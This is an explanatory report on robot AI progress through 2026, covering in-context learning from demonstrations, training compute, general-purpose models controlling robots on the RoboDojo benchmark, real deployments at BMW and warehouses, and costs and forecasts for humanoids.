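Let $D$ be the demonstration, $o$ what the robot currently observes, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. A fine-tuning step changes the parameters to reduce the error $L$ on the demonstration, and the new policy then acts without it:

$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta;D),\qquad a\sim\pi_{\theta'}(a\mid o)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Prompting keeps the parameters as they are and makes the demonstration part of the input:

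$$a\sim\pi_{\theta}(a\mid D,o)$$

The second formula is useful only if the network can work out what $D$ implies for $o$. A transformer has a way to do this, because it compares the current moment with each earlier moment in its window and takes the most information from the ones that match best. If the match with moment $i$ has score $s_i$, that moment gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

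Suppose a demonstration of unzipping a pouch contains three moments: reaching for the pouch, gripping the zipper and letting go. The robot has just gripped a zipper, and the three moments score 1, 4 and 0. Their weights are then 5, 94 and 2 percent, so the network draws almost entirely on the moment when the person gripped the zipper and on the pull that followed. Other parts of the network combine this with the current image, so the robot pulls along its own zipper instead of following the recorded path. A real network does this many times, with features that are harder to name.

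Learning a task from a demonstration of a few seconds requires a model that can already grip and pull. The demonstration can show the robot what to do but can't teach it to grasp from scratch, as Li (2026) explains in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*.

Generalist AI didn't train GEN-1.5 to use demonstrations, and it offers two hypotheses about where the ability came from. One is that physical work has the same statistics as language. A few words are very common and most are rare, but a rare word that has just appeared, such as a character's name, is likely to appear again soon. A model therefore predicts text better if it uses what came earlier, and researchers have linked this pattern in text to language models' ability to learn from examples. Similarly, a worker who picks up an oddly shaped bracket will probably handle another within seconds, though such brackets are rare in the data overall.

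The other hypothesis is that the network learns to follow examples because work is repetitive. If a packer fills a box every ten seconds, a 30-second clip contains three rounds, and the easiest way to predict the third is to continue the pattern of the first two. A physical prompt would then resemble an earlier round. If this is right, assembly-line footage may be valuable for teaching robots to learn from examples, even though it seems to lack variety.

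Neither hypothesis explains everything. GEN-1.5 was pretrained on continuous recordings, which had no abrupt jumps like the one in a prompt from the demonstration to the robot's own scene. Generalist AI could test the repetition hypothesis by pretraining a model on data with the repeated rounds removed, but it has not reported doing so.

The robot could do more than copy a demonstration. When operators put two separate demonstrations into the context window, one of unzipping a pouch and one of taking out money, it did both in sequence and added the movements in between. A demonstration recorded in a simulator also worked as a prompt for a real robot, although the pretraining data contained no simulation.

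### The comparison with GPT-3

GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, made this kind of learning famous. According to Generalist AI, it averaged roughly 45 percent accuracy across a broad set of language tasks with one example in its prompt, and up to about 65 percent with around 100. Li reports that Ted Xiao, who worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, called learning from one demonstration a "holy grail" of robotics and said that GEN-1.5 reminded him of first using GPT-3.

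The percentages can't be compared. GPT-3's tests covered many kinds of language task, including multiple-choice ones where guessing earns points. GEN-1.5 was tested on ten tasks that each take seconds. GPT-3 also improved just by receiving more examples, while GEN-1.5's rise from 59 to 83 percent required parameter updates. The 50 demonstrations wouldn't have fit in GEN-1.5's context window, because they amount to five minutes of recordings, ten times the window's length.

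It is also unclear how new the tasks were to the model. Half a million hours of data on people at work probably include many zippers and jars, so the prompt may mostly select a skill the model has already learned. A comparison with a written instruction such as "unzip the pouch" would help show how much the demonstration adds, but Generalist AI has not published one for the ten tasks.

### Longer tasks from one video

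Skild AI made that comparison for S1, the model that later learned soccer. *Introducing S1*, also from August, describes how the model was trained specifically to follow demonstrations. Each pretraining example pairs a demonstration with a recording of a robot doing the same task, often in a different place or with a different body, and includes no written instruction. The model therefore has to infer the demonstrator's goal to predict the robot's motion reliably.

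Skild trained this video-prompted model and a language-prompted one on the same data, in amounts from 1,000 to 100,000 hours. With 1,000 hours, the language-prompted model did better on familiar tasks, at 53 percent against 43. With 100,000 hours, the video-prompted model completed 66 percent of the steps in unfamiliar tasks, and the language-prompted model completed 9 percent. The language-prompted model needed fine-tuning on about 380 demonstrations per task to match what the other model did with one video, but it reached 86 percent with 2,000 demonstrations.

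These tasks can last up to ten minutes, such as potting a plant or making pancakes. For the plant, Skild's staff started recording at 9:16 p.m. and the robot began working at 9:27. The 66 percent success rate is per step, and people intervened after failures so that the robot could attempt every step. At that rate, a robot would complete ten steps in a row without help in under 2 percent of attempts.

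Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, regards the results of Generalist AI, Skild and two other teams as conclusive evidence that robots can learn in context at scale. But he notes that, unlike in language models, the ability often doesn't arise by itself in robots, and developers usually have to train for it. GEN-1.5 is the main exception. Skild's approach needs matched pairs of recordings, while Generalist AI's needs only continuous ones, so the data developers should collect depends on which approach turns out better.

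### What one pass through the data takes

Adapting a model to a new task came to require less data, time and compute largely because developers used more of them in pretraining. Skild says that a robust policy for a moderately complex task normally takes tens to hundreds of hours of task data. At 100 hours per task, half a million hours would be enough to train 5,000 separate specialist policies. Pretraining on that much data saves recording time only if people eventually use the model for more than about 5,000 tasks, or if the specialists would fail in ways that broad experience prevents.

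Processing the data can be quick. At the speed Generalist AI reported, one pass through GEN-0's data, about 31 years of experience, would take four and a half days. That is about 2,500 times real time, or 60,000 hours of recordings a day, so the company's computers could process a week's new recordings in four hours.

At GEN-0's speed, one pass through GEN-1's half a million hours of recordings would take a little over eight days. GEN-1.5 had been training for more than eight months when the company announced it. The company left the run going because every metric it tracked kept improving. Eight months at GEN-0's speed would cover nearly 15 million hours, or about 29 passes through half a million hours. The real number is probably smaller, since the dataset has grown and a larger model would run more slowly.

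### A hundredth of the computation

Despite these long runs, robot models have used little computation compared with language models. Epoch AI estimated how many arithmetic operations were used to train each of 26 models that had handled objects on real robots. Its estimates include the training of any language or image model the robot model was built on.

| Model | Released | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
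| GPT-2 (language) | 2019 | $1.9\times10^{21}$ |
| GPT-3 (language) | 2020 | $3.1\times10^{23}$ |
| OpenVLA (robots) | 2024 | $1.1\times10^{23}$ |
| π0.5 (robots) | 2025 | $6.1\times10^{22}$ |
| GR00T N1.5 (robots) | 2025 | $5.8\times10^{23}$ |
| Grok 4 (language) | 2025 | $5\times10^{26}$ |

Epoch AI fitted a trend to the largest models of each kind and found that robot models used about 1 percent as much training compute as frontier models in August 2025. It estimates that training compute grows about 4.5 times a year for robot models and about 5 times a year for frontier language models, so the gap was not closing.

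Even 1 percent overstates the computation used for robot training, because much of the total went into the underlying language and image models. OpenVLA's own training took 21,504 A100 chip-hours. At an A100's peak speed of $3.12\times10^{14}$ operations a second, that is at most $2.4\times10^{22}$ operations, under a quarter of the total including its underlying models. The largest robot-specific run that Epoch AI identified, for GR00T N1.5, took about $10^{23}$ operations, a five-thousandth of Grok 4's total.

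These figures are more than a year old, exclude the computation used to generate simulated data, and leave out models such as Gemini Robotics, whose developers published too little information. GEN-1.5's eight-month run could well have used much more computation, but Generalist AI has not disclosed the amount.

### Data or compute?

Epoch AI attributes much of the gap to a shortage of data and limits in robot hardware. Many of the laboratories with the strongest robot models also train far larger language models, so they have the chips but presumably can't use them effectively for robots.

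A rough calculation supports this. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with $N$ parameters needs about

$$C=6\,N\,D_{\text{tok}}$$

operations for one pass through $D_{\text{tok}}$ tokens. Suppose a model has 7 billion parameters and receives images from three cameras once a second, at OpenVLA's 256 tokens per image. An hour of recordings is then 2.8 million tokens, and a million hours comes to about $1.2\times10^{23}$ operations, still more than 4,000 times less than Grok 4 used. A developer could use more images per second, but neighboring frames are nearly identical. Reaching Grok 4's total would take vastly more recordings, many more passes or a much larger model.

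Data still limits most robotics teams, which have a few thousand hours at most. Generalist AI wrote in November 2025 that robotics was no longer limited by data, and this may be true for its own models. GEN-1.5 kept improving for eight months, which suggests that compute was at least part of what limited it. Xiaomi also left most of its data out of its scaling tests to save compute. Even companies with a million hours may lack variety in their data, which more compute can't supply.

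Devoting more computation to the language model inside a robot model might not help much. Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) notes that small vision-language models already parse commands and identify objects well enough, so a better language model rarely makes a better robot model.

### The model has to keep up with the robot

Developers of language models can also use more computation by making the model larger, since a chatbot can take a minute to answer. Robot developers have less room to do this, because the model has to run in real time while the robot arm moves.

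A dense network uses all of its parameters each time it runs. If the robot's onboard computer can read 200 gigabytes a second from memory and each parameter takes one byte, a 7-billion-parameter model needs at least 35 milliseconds per run and a 70-billion-parameter model needs at least 350. In 350 milliseconds, a hand moving at half a meter a second travels 17.5 centimeters, and the object it is reaching for may also move.

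Faster movement leaves a robot less time to compute and blurs its camera images, according to Generalist AI. The company's GEN-1 model folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with roughly 34 for GEN-0 and π0. GEN-1.5 outputs 100 commands a second, so it has to plan several at a time.

The long window adds to the computing load. If GEN-1.5 kept three images of 256 tokens five times a second, 30 seconds of video would take up about 115,000 tokens. A model can store its intermediate results for earlier images instead of recomputing them, but they take up memory, and the chip still has to read them for each new prediction. To make GEN-1 fast enough, Generalist AI wrote its own low-level chip programs and developed a new way to organize these stored results. A window long enough for a ten-minute demonstration would hold 20 times as much, unless the developers compressed the video heavily.

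Developers can run a large model on a server, as Google did with RT-2, but a slow network connection can then stall the robot. They can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which moves the extra computation into training, which doesn't have to run in real time.

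## 2026: general-purpose AI models controlling robots directly

In 2026, researchers connected robots over the network to the largest general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, without first fine-tuning the models for the robots. People mostly use these models to write software and answer questions.

A general model can control a robot in two ways. It can write a program, run it, read the error messages and fix it, as it would with any other software. Or it can choose each motion itself from the camera images.

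### Writing the program

In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not operate an off-the-shelf robot dog by itself because it got stuck trying to connect to the dog, according to Ilie, Freeman and Troy of Anthropic. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 could program the dog about 20 times as fast as the fastest human team.

Such programs usually call ready-made functions, which can hide how much of the work a person did. If an engineer has already written a function that stacks a list of objects in order, the model only has to list the objects. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such functions help. They collected 187 simulated tasks and ran their main comparison on seven, including lifting a cube, wiping up a spill and inserting a peg. Twelve language models wrote the programs, with 100 trials of each task in each condition.

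In the easiest condition, the models had ready-made functions and the exact position of every object. The researchers first replaced the exact positions with camera data, then replaced the ready-made functions with basic ones, such as finding a named object in a picture or calculating the joint angles that put the hand in a given place. Finally, they removed the examples of how to use the basic functions. Average success fell at each stage. Crashes explain only part of the decline, so many programs must have run without crashing and still failed the task.

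None of the models matched programs written by the researchers, which succeeded 88.5 percent of the time. But the researchers could test and debug their programs before the final trials, while the models had one try.

Most models did better when they could read a program's output and write another program without anyone resetting the scene. Adding camera images gave worse results than text alone. Fu and colleagues suspect the reason is that models rarely train on code and pictures of physical work together. Having a vision-language model describe in words what had changed in the scene helped much more. With these descriptions and repeated tries, models using basic functions did about as well as models that had the same help plus ready-made functions.

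Those language models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones write more careful programs. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reproduces a function Astra wrote for itself that lowers a gripper 8 millimeters at a time and checks after each step whether the gripper is more than a centimeter off to the side.

### Choosing motions from images

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested the second approach on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms. One decision works like this:

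1. The model receives images from three cameras, the positions of both arms and a text record of the attempt so far.
2. It writes a target position, rotation and opening for one or both grippers, or gives up.
3. Conventional software plans a path for the joints, and the robot follows it.
4. The model receives new images and a report of how far the gripper ended up from its target.

RoboDojo reports a success rate, which counts only finished tasks, and a score from 0 to 100, which includes partial credit. Astra scored 28.97 and succeeded in 22.48 percent of 2,100 attempts, ahead of all 40 specialist policies on the public leaderboard. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 scored 20.07 and succeeded 13.93 percent of the time. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 1.13 with the same software.

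Astra's lead came from two of the five groups of tasks. DM0.5 was the best specialist overall.

| Group | Astra | DM0.5 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New objects and layouts | 33.4 | 15.8 | 23.5 |
| Precision | 12.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 |
| Long tasks | 21.5 | 33.7 | 38.4 |
| Memory | 43.0 | 47.7 | 7.8 |
| Open-ended instructions | 34.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 |

Astra arranged objects to form the largest possible number in 60 percent of attempts, while no specialist did so in more than 5 percent. In a mahjong task, Astra could identify the tile that matched the opponent's play but failed all 50 attempts, while one specialist succeeded in 90 percent. The comparison isn't quite even, because Zhang and colleagues gave the general models a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the specialists did not have.

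Simple geometry explains some of the trouble with precision. If an object appears in pixel column $u$ of an image whose center column is $c$, its sideways distance from the camera's axis is

$$X=\frac{(u-c)\,Z}{f},$$

where $Z$ is its distance in front of the camera and $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. According to *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), RoboDojo's head camera produces images 640 pixels wide that cover about 96 degrees, which makes $f$ about 288. At a distance of 1 meter, one pixel covers 3.5 millimeters. An error of one pixel hardly matters for picking up a banana but can ruin an attempt to put a tube in a rack. A color image also doesn't contain $Z$, so the model has to estimate it.

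Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) found in *JustRUA* that much of Astra's weakness came from the software around it. They let Astra keep every image from an attempt instead of only those from the last two turns, and stopped each motion after 0.8 seconds so that Astra could look again. They also gave it gripper readings, along with distance maps that another network estimated from the color images, and let it run code to calculate 3D positions. On a sample of 111 attempts covering all 42 tasks, the score rose from 29.7 to 50.3. The precision score rose from 12.7 to 29.1, about the level of the best specialists.

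The distance maps were often wrong by tens of centimeters, yet they cut the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16 in 42 attempts. Knowing which of two objects is closer may be enough to help.

### Comparing the RoboDojo scores

In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the model scored 64.9 percent on the simulated version of RoboDojo, compared with 27.6 for Fable 5.1, 39.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 29.8 for Astra. Anthropic writes these figures as percentages, but they are probably scores with partial credit rather than success rates, because Astra's 29.8 is close to its public score of 28.97 and well above its success rate of 22.48 percent. If so, Fable 5.2's 64.9 and Xiaomi's 20.07 use the same simulated tasks and the same measure.

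| System | Score | Tested by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 20.1 | public leaderboard |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.0 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra, improved software | 50.3 | Wang and colleagues, 111 attempts |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.9 | Anthropic |

The testers and the software around the models still differ, and changing the software alone added 20 points to Astra's score. Software probably doesn't explain Fable's improvement, since Anthropic would have had little reason to run Fable 5.1 and 5.2 differently.

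A result from outside Anthropic is also consistent with the company's figures. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a test of Opus 5.5 on 54 RoboDojo setups, covering the 42 tasks, 12 of them in two layouts. The model succeeded in 20 setups (37 percent) on the first attempt and in 26 within three attempts. The researchers concluded that it made good decisions about the task but handled contact poorly.

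### Recovering from mistakes

General models recover from mistakes better than policies trained by imitation, whose errors tend to compound. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) studied Astra's attempts on 12 benchmarks. Astra wrote down the aim of each action, and a separate run judged from the images whether the action had achieved it. The researchers checked these judgments against human labels for 400 actions.

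About half of the successful attempts included at least one failed action that Astra later corrected. It eventually recovered from 57.7 percent of all failed actions. Attempts with one or two failures succeeded 40 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for attempts with none.

Most failures were physical, such as missed grasps, and Astra recovered from misaligned parts less often than from missed grasps. Only 0.2 percent of the failed actions involved the wrong object, category or order. That figure probably understates such errors, because Du and colleagues counted only actions that contradicted Astra's stated aim. If Astra aimed for the wrong cup and picked it up, the action would count as a success.

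### Twenty seconds per decision

易 reports, citing an October NVIDIA study, that Astra succeeded 74.8 percent of the time on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks with written instructions. The result depends partly on how much work the tester allows. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports 57.1 percent with the standard budget and 69.2 percent with ten times as much. Both are far above the 28 percent achieved by π0.5, the best VLA in that comparison.

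In the first test, Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds per decision, about 250 times as long as π0 needs for a chunk of motion. *AgentMem* (2026) notes that this average includes network delay and covers only successful attempts. An attempt at a RoboDojo task contains at most 20 seconds of robot motion, but Zhang and colleagues allowed Astra up to 100 decisions per attempt, which would take about 31 minutes at that rate.

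A robot can wait for the model controlling it when nothing in the scene is moving. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), Astra watched a video of someone fitting two pairs of parts together, then completed the same task in all five attempts, taking just under ten minutes on average. Fable 5.1 succeeded in three of five attempts and averaged about 28 minutes.

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a simulated 30-second walk that took 250 decisions of about 40 seconds each, or 2.8 hours of computing. The researchers had to pause the simulated physics during each decision, which is impossible with a real robot, so a real one would have fallen during the first decision.

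### Where Astra's ability came from

Vedder writes that Astra was the first publicly released vision-language model pretrained on both head-camera video of people and teleoperation data, and that this is why it can control robots. If he is right, the best evidence for using general-purpose models to control robots also supports recording robot data.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not confirm Vedder's claim about what the model was trained on. Vedder cites tests by Robocurve as evidence that Astra can control robots. Zhang and colleagues describe the Robocurve results as strong but based on a small custom set of tasks. These tests can't show what OpenAI trained Astra on, so the claim rests on Vedder, who helped build π0.7 and competes with OpenAI's approach.

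The jump from GPT-5.5's 1.13 to Astra's 28.97 is consistent with his account, since Zhang and colleagues used the same software for both models. But Astra also improved at using a computer, which requires choosing a precise place in an image, so robot data isn't the only possible explanation.

### A slow planner over a fast robot model

Developers can also combine the two kinds of model. The general model periodically checks the scene, chooses the next step and sends the robot model an instruction. The robot model turns the instruction into movements, which it updates several times a second, and a faster controller drives the joints. When the robot model stops, the general model checks the result and decides whether to repeat the step.

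Suppose a robot model succeeds at 95 percent of its steps. If the planner notices every failure and one retry is possible, a step fails only when both tries fail:

$$1-(1-0.95)^2=99.75\%$$

For a 20-step job, the chance of success rises from 36 to 95 percent. In practice a failure may break something or go unnoticed, but NVIDIA saw a similar gain in toy assembly when a reasoning model supervised GR00T 2.

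This arrangement also needs less computation from the general model. Astra paired with π0.5 used 625 million tokens on 50 RoboDojo trials, compared with 1.13 billion when Astra chose every motion. The pair succeeded 48 percent of the time on the tasks tested. But pairing a planner with a robot model doesn't always work well. In *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), GPT-5.5 directed π0 in 33 hands of poker, and the robot completed four of them.

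### Will general models replace specialist ones?

Vedder expects robot learning to follow the same path as language models, and a developer with a general model and enough robot data could have that model do the specialist's job. Organizations are already moving in this direction. In November, OpenAI disbanded its separate robotics research team and moved the researchers into the team that builds its core models, according to Fortune reporting summarized by 易. At the launch of GR00T 2, Jim Fan of NVIDIA joked that winter was coming for robotics researchers, then said that summer had arrived.

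The RoboDojo results also weaken the Foundation for American Innovation's argument that a better language model rarely makes a better robot model. Specialist models scored in the low single digits on open-ended instructions, so they failed partly because they couldn't work out what to do.

The objection is that general models are slow, have little sense of touch and handle tight fits badly. The precision gap has narrowed fastest, since better software brought Astra level with specialists within two months. It is less clear how much the lack of touch matters. Astra placed and aligned real objects in 12 of 15 trials without force readings, but those were the easiest tasks in the test, and unsafe motions damaged equipment in the real-robot tests by Zhang and colleagues. Anthropic showed Fable 5.2 handling a Rubik's cube and unscrewing a bottle cap on a real robot, but 易 notes that the company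 did not publish success rates.

Speed and cost look like the most lasting advantages of specialist models. Wang and colleagues' best setup cost at least $12.53 per attempt and produced at most 20 seconds of motion. A teleoperator paid $20 an hour would earn 11 cents in that time. Prices are falling, and Anthropic charges 20 percent less per token for Fable 5.2 than for its predecessor. But general models would have to become hundreds of times faster to catch a falling cup.

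Developers may not need to wait for that. They could record a general model's successful attempts and train a small, fast network to imitate them, as they already train student policies to copy teacher policies in simulation. The network on the robot would still be specialized, but the company that owns the general model could build it without buying as many demonstrations.

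## What the pace of progress implies for when AI becomes physically capable

Robots in late 2026 can attempt far more tasks than robots could in 2024, whether they run specialist or general-purpose models. How soon AI becomes "physically capable" depends on the standard. A buyer could check the three standards below, though their exact thresholds are judgment calls.

| Standard | Test | Late 2026 |
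| --- | --- | --- |
| New simple tasks on request | An outsider picks a short task in a room the robot has never seen. The robot gets an instruction or one demonstration, does no further training, and succeeds in nine of ten attempts. | about 40 to 60 percent success in developers' own tests |
| A paid shift | The robot works eight hours for a customer at 80 percent of a person's speed or better, and needs help at most once. | reliable enough at a few fixed jobs, but speed is often lower or unreported |
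| Most physical jobs | Robots pass the shift test in jobs that employ more than half of all manual workers, from cooks to plumbers. | not close |

### New tasks on request

NVIDIA's GR00T 2 succeeded in 40 percent of attempts at tasks it had never performed, and Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 succeeded in 59 percent of attempts after one demonstration of each task.

*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that in September the humanoid maker Figure tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. The robots finished the whole task in 56 percent of attempts, compared with 9 percent for a model trained without Figure's recordings of human behavior. Making a bed takes longer than most of NVIDIA's tasks, but Figure varied the homes much more than the chores.

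The developers chose the tasks in all of these tests. Y Combinator's *Robocurve* describes a startup that wants to change this by testing other companies' models on real robots. Its founders say that nobody runs good standardized benchmarks for robots, so no one knows how good anyone else is. In an early test, they found that Claude Fable 5 could complete simple tasks with a pair of robot arms, sometimes better than leading open robot models. Robocurve would profit from demand for independent tests, but their complaint seems fair.

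### Robots at paid work

One of the best-documented humanoid jobs was at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes the company's second-generation robot working ten-hour weekday shifts, moving sheet-metal parts from racks to a welding fixture. The robot ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. BMW Group also says it supported production of more than 30,000 cars.

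The robot had to place parts within 5 millimeters and finish each cycle in 84 seconds. Figure aimed for more than 99 percent accuracy and no human interventions, but it published only these goals, not the results. Each cycle loaded three parts, so the reported total of 90,000 parts took about 30,000 cycles, which works out to roughly 150 seconds of running time per cycle. Some of that time probably went into testing and waiting for the line, so the robot may have met the 84-second limit in normal production, but the published totals aren't detailed enough to confirm this.

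BMW has less reason than Figure to exaggerate. Its logistics chief, Ulrich Wieland, told the New York Times in August 2026 that humanoids are "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). He was talking about a newer trial in which a Figure robot moves components into trolleys.

Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics that carries bins called totes around warehouses, has the longest record. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) cites a securities filing showing that Digit robots had worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites. At 2,000 hours per person per year, that equals one year's work by about 32 people. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports from another filing that Digit moved about 25,000 totes for the parts maker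 Schaeffler with roughly 98 percent operational accuracy. If every inaccuracy was a failed tote, about 500 failed, or one in 50, a rate that would be unacceptable for a human warehouse worker.

Some robots with fixed jobs do better. By AgiBot's own count, its electronics line had about one failure a day, which would pass the reliability part of the shift test. But Sellers notes that each of the leading humanoid deployments covers only one task in one controlled area.

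### What a video can show

Videos often make robots look more capable than these records suggest. Suppose a robot succeeds in only 10 percent of its attempts. If the company films 20 attempts, the chance of getting at least one good one is

$$1-0.9^{20}=88\%.$$

A good video therefore proves that the robot can do the task, but gives almost no evidence of how often it succeeds. Viewers also need to know whether a person was steering the robot, whether the film was sped up, and who arranged the room. The roboticist Rodney Brooks noticed that the homes in Figure's 2025 videos were much tidier than real homes. Anthropic's film of Fable 5.2 handling a Rubik's cube is the same kind of evidence. The BMW totals are better evidence because they include months of ordinary days, even though Figure did not report the interventions.

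### Where the humanoids go

Companies are shipping many more humanoids, but nobody has an exact count. Estimates for the first half of 2026, from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) and Sellers, differ by more than half:

| Who counted | Shipped, January to June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 |
| IDC | close to 25,000 |
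| An alliance of the Chinese humanoid industry | over 30,000, Chinese makers only |

Counterpoint's count of humanoid robots nearly quadrupled in a year, and IDC's more than quintupled. Counterpoint recorded another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Chinese manufacturers built about 95 percent of the robots IDC counted. Fortune (2026) reported that Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred robots or fewer in 2025.

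Most of these robots don't do physical jobs. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that more than 60 percent of the first-half shipments went to entertainment, research and data collection, and about 19 percent to guiding or serving the public. Manufacturing received 13 percent and logistics 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots. A robot that dances at a park can repeat the same motions, so its sale is weak evidence that robots can do physical work. The share in IDC's broader category of real-world work rose from about 16 percent in 2025 to 30 percent, but most of the third quarter's growth came from robots that serve consumers in parks, shops and other public places.

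### The case for fast progress

The optimistic argument has four premises: training data is growing, performance improves with more data, adapting a model to a new job is getting easier, and general-purpose AI is speeding up the engineering.

The growth in data is well established. The largest collections grew about a hundredfold in two years, and humanoids themselves could now add to them, because IDC lists government data-collection centers among the main buyers. If 5,000 humanoids each recorded for 2,000 hours a year and a third of the time was usable, they would produce 3.3 million hours a year. That is about 140 times the teleoperated data NVIDIA used for GR00T 2. (The number of robots is a guess, and each would need an operator.)

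So far, performance has improved with more training data. Figure's jump from 9 to 56 percent fits the pattern in the scaling studies, although two models are too few to show the shape of the curve. It is much less clear that the improvement will continue at the same rate.

Adapting a robot model to a new task now takes little time or compute. 易 reports that fine-tuning GR00T 2 on a new task took about 30 minutes on a single gaming chip. But putting a robot to work is expensive. Agility's customers pay about $500,000 to try Digit in their own operations, according to Sellers. Much of that presumably pays for connecting the robot to the customer's other machines, making the site safe and having engineers on hand, and better training data doesn't remove those costs.

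General-purpose AI speeds up software work, from programming a robot dog to building simulations, and Vedder thinks only one big research problem remains. Hardware development will probably speed up less. Figure's robot ran on BMW's line for months, and its forearm failed more often than any other part. Figure then redesigned the wrist electronics for its next robot. An AI system could design the new circuit quickly, but finding out which part wears out after 1,000 hours still requires running the robot for a long time.

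### Brooks on touch

Brooks, who cofounded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, is the best-known critic of this optimism. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual work as well as people do, and more cheaply, any time within decades.

He agrees that networks trained on huge datasets transformed speech recognition, image labeling and language, but argues that engineers first had to give the networks the right input. Speech software, for example, usually splits sound into short frames and frequency bands before learning from it. The techniques for this were developed for telephone networks, where engineers had worked out what a listener needs to understand speech. He says robot companies have skipped this step for hands, because they record how hands move but not the forces and touch that guide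 them. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch (Fortune, 2025).

Brooks's conclusion depends on how many jobs need touch. He cites his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimated in 2025 that robots trained on demonstrations were precise to about 1 to 3 centimeters. That estimate is out of date. After practicing on real hardware, robots have since driven tiny screws and fitted parts with a millimeter or less to spare. Holson also proposed 15 challenges that any eight-year-old could do, such as cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. Physical Intelligence succeeded about half of the time on the tasks it tried from this "Robot Olympics", which is better than Brooks's essay suggests but far from a child's level.

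His point about the hands themselves has held up better. Brooks writes that nobody has built jointed fingers with the strength and lifespan that industry needs, so most working robots still use two-fingered grippers or suction cups. Digit has grippers too. This matters less for carrying boxes than for cooking, nursing or repairing a sink, which a robot would have to do to pass the broadest standard.

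Brooks has a commercial interest in his view, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids. But the companies he criticizes also have a commercial interest, since they need investors to believe the opposite.

### Cost, wear and safety

Even a capable robot has to be worth its price. Agility expects to rent out Digit for about $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 setup fee, or $107,000 a year over five years. The hourly cost depends mostly on how long it works:

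| Hours worked per year | Cost per hour | Cost per hour of human-speed work, if the robot is half as fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 (one shift) | $54 | $107 |
| 6,000 (nearly around the clock) | $18 | $36 |

The yearly cost of a robot also depends on how long it lasts. Buying the humanoid Digit costs about $200,000, plus $20,000 for setup and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. That comes to $80,000 a year if the robot lasts five years, or $146,000 a year if it lasts only two. Some humanoids are cheaper, and IDC's figures imply an average price of about $29,600, but many of the cheaper ones are small models for research and performances.

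Humanoids also compete with simpler machines. Ben Armstrong of MIT told the New York Times that they can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". Conveyor belts work without hands, and General Motors is testing robot arms without legs. This suggests that humanoid sales are a poor measure of progress toward physically capable AI, because a trained policy can also control an arm on wheels.

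Safety could delay robots that already work well. O'Brien (2026) explains in *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* that factories usually fence off large industrial robots from people. Agility's cofounder promises that upcoming versions of Digit will be able to work alongside people. Two-legged robots pose an extra problem because they fall over when their power is cut, which is the usual way to make a machine safe. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 meters away from a full-size walking robot, which would rule out tasks such as helping someone out of bed.

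Self-driving cars show how long the last part of development can take. Google started its project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020. The cars could handle most roads long before that, and much of the remaining time went into rare situations. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether the driverless taxi business succeeds. The same measure would be useful for robots.

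Robots could develop faster or slower than self-driving cars did. Companies can use imperfect robots much earlier than imperfect cars, because a car's mistakes can kill people, while a robot that drops a towel can pick it up again. But driving is one task, done with a steering wheel and two pedals, while manual work is thousands of tasks. Car companies could also collect data from ordinary drivers, who were already on the road.

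### Dated forecasts

Most published forecasts predict how many humanoids companies will sell, which depends on price and fashion as well as on what the robots can do. The table combines figures from Sellers, Crowe, Fortune and Y Combinator with Morgan Stanley's estimate, which the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) published.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rodney Brooks | September 2025 | no humanoids that match people at manual work for decades |
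| Gartner | January 2026 | fewer than 20 companies using humanoids in production, in factories or supply chains, through 2028 |
| Morgan Stanley | June 2026 | 446,000 humanoids a year in China by 2030 |
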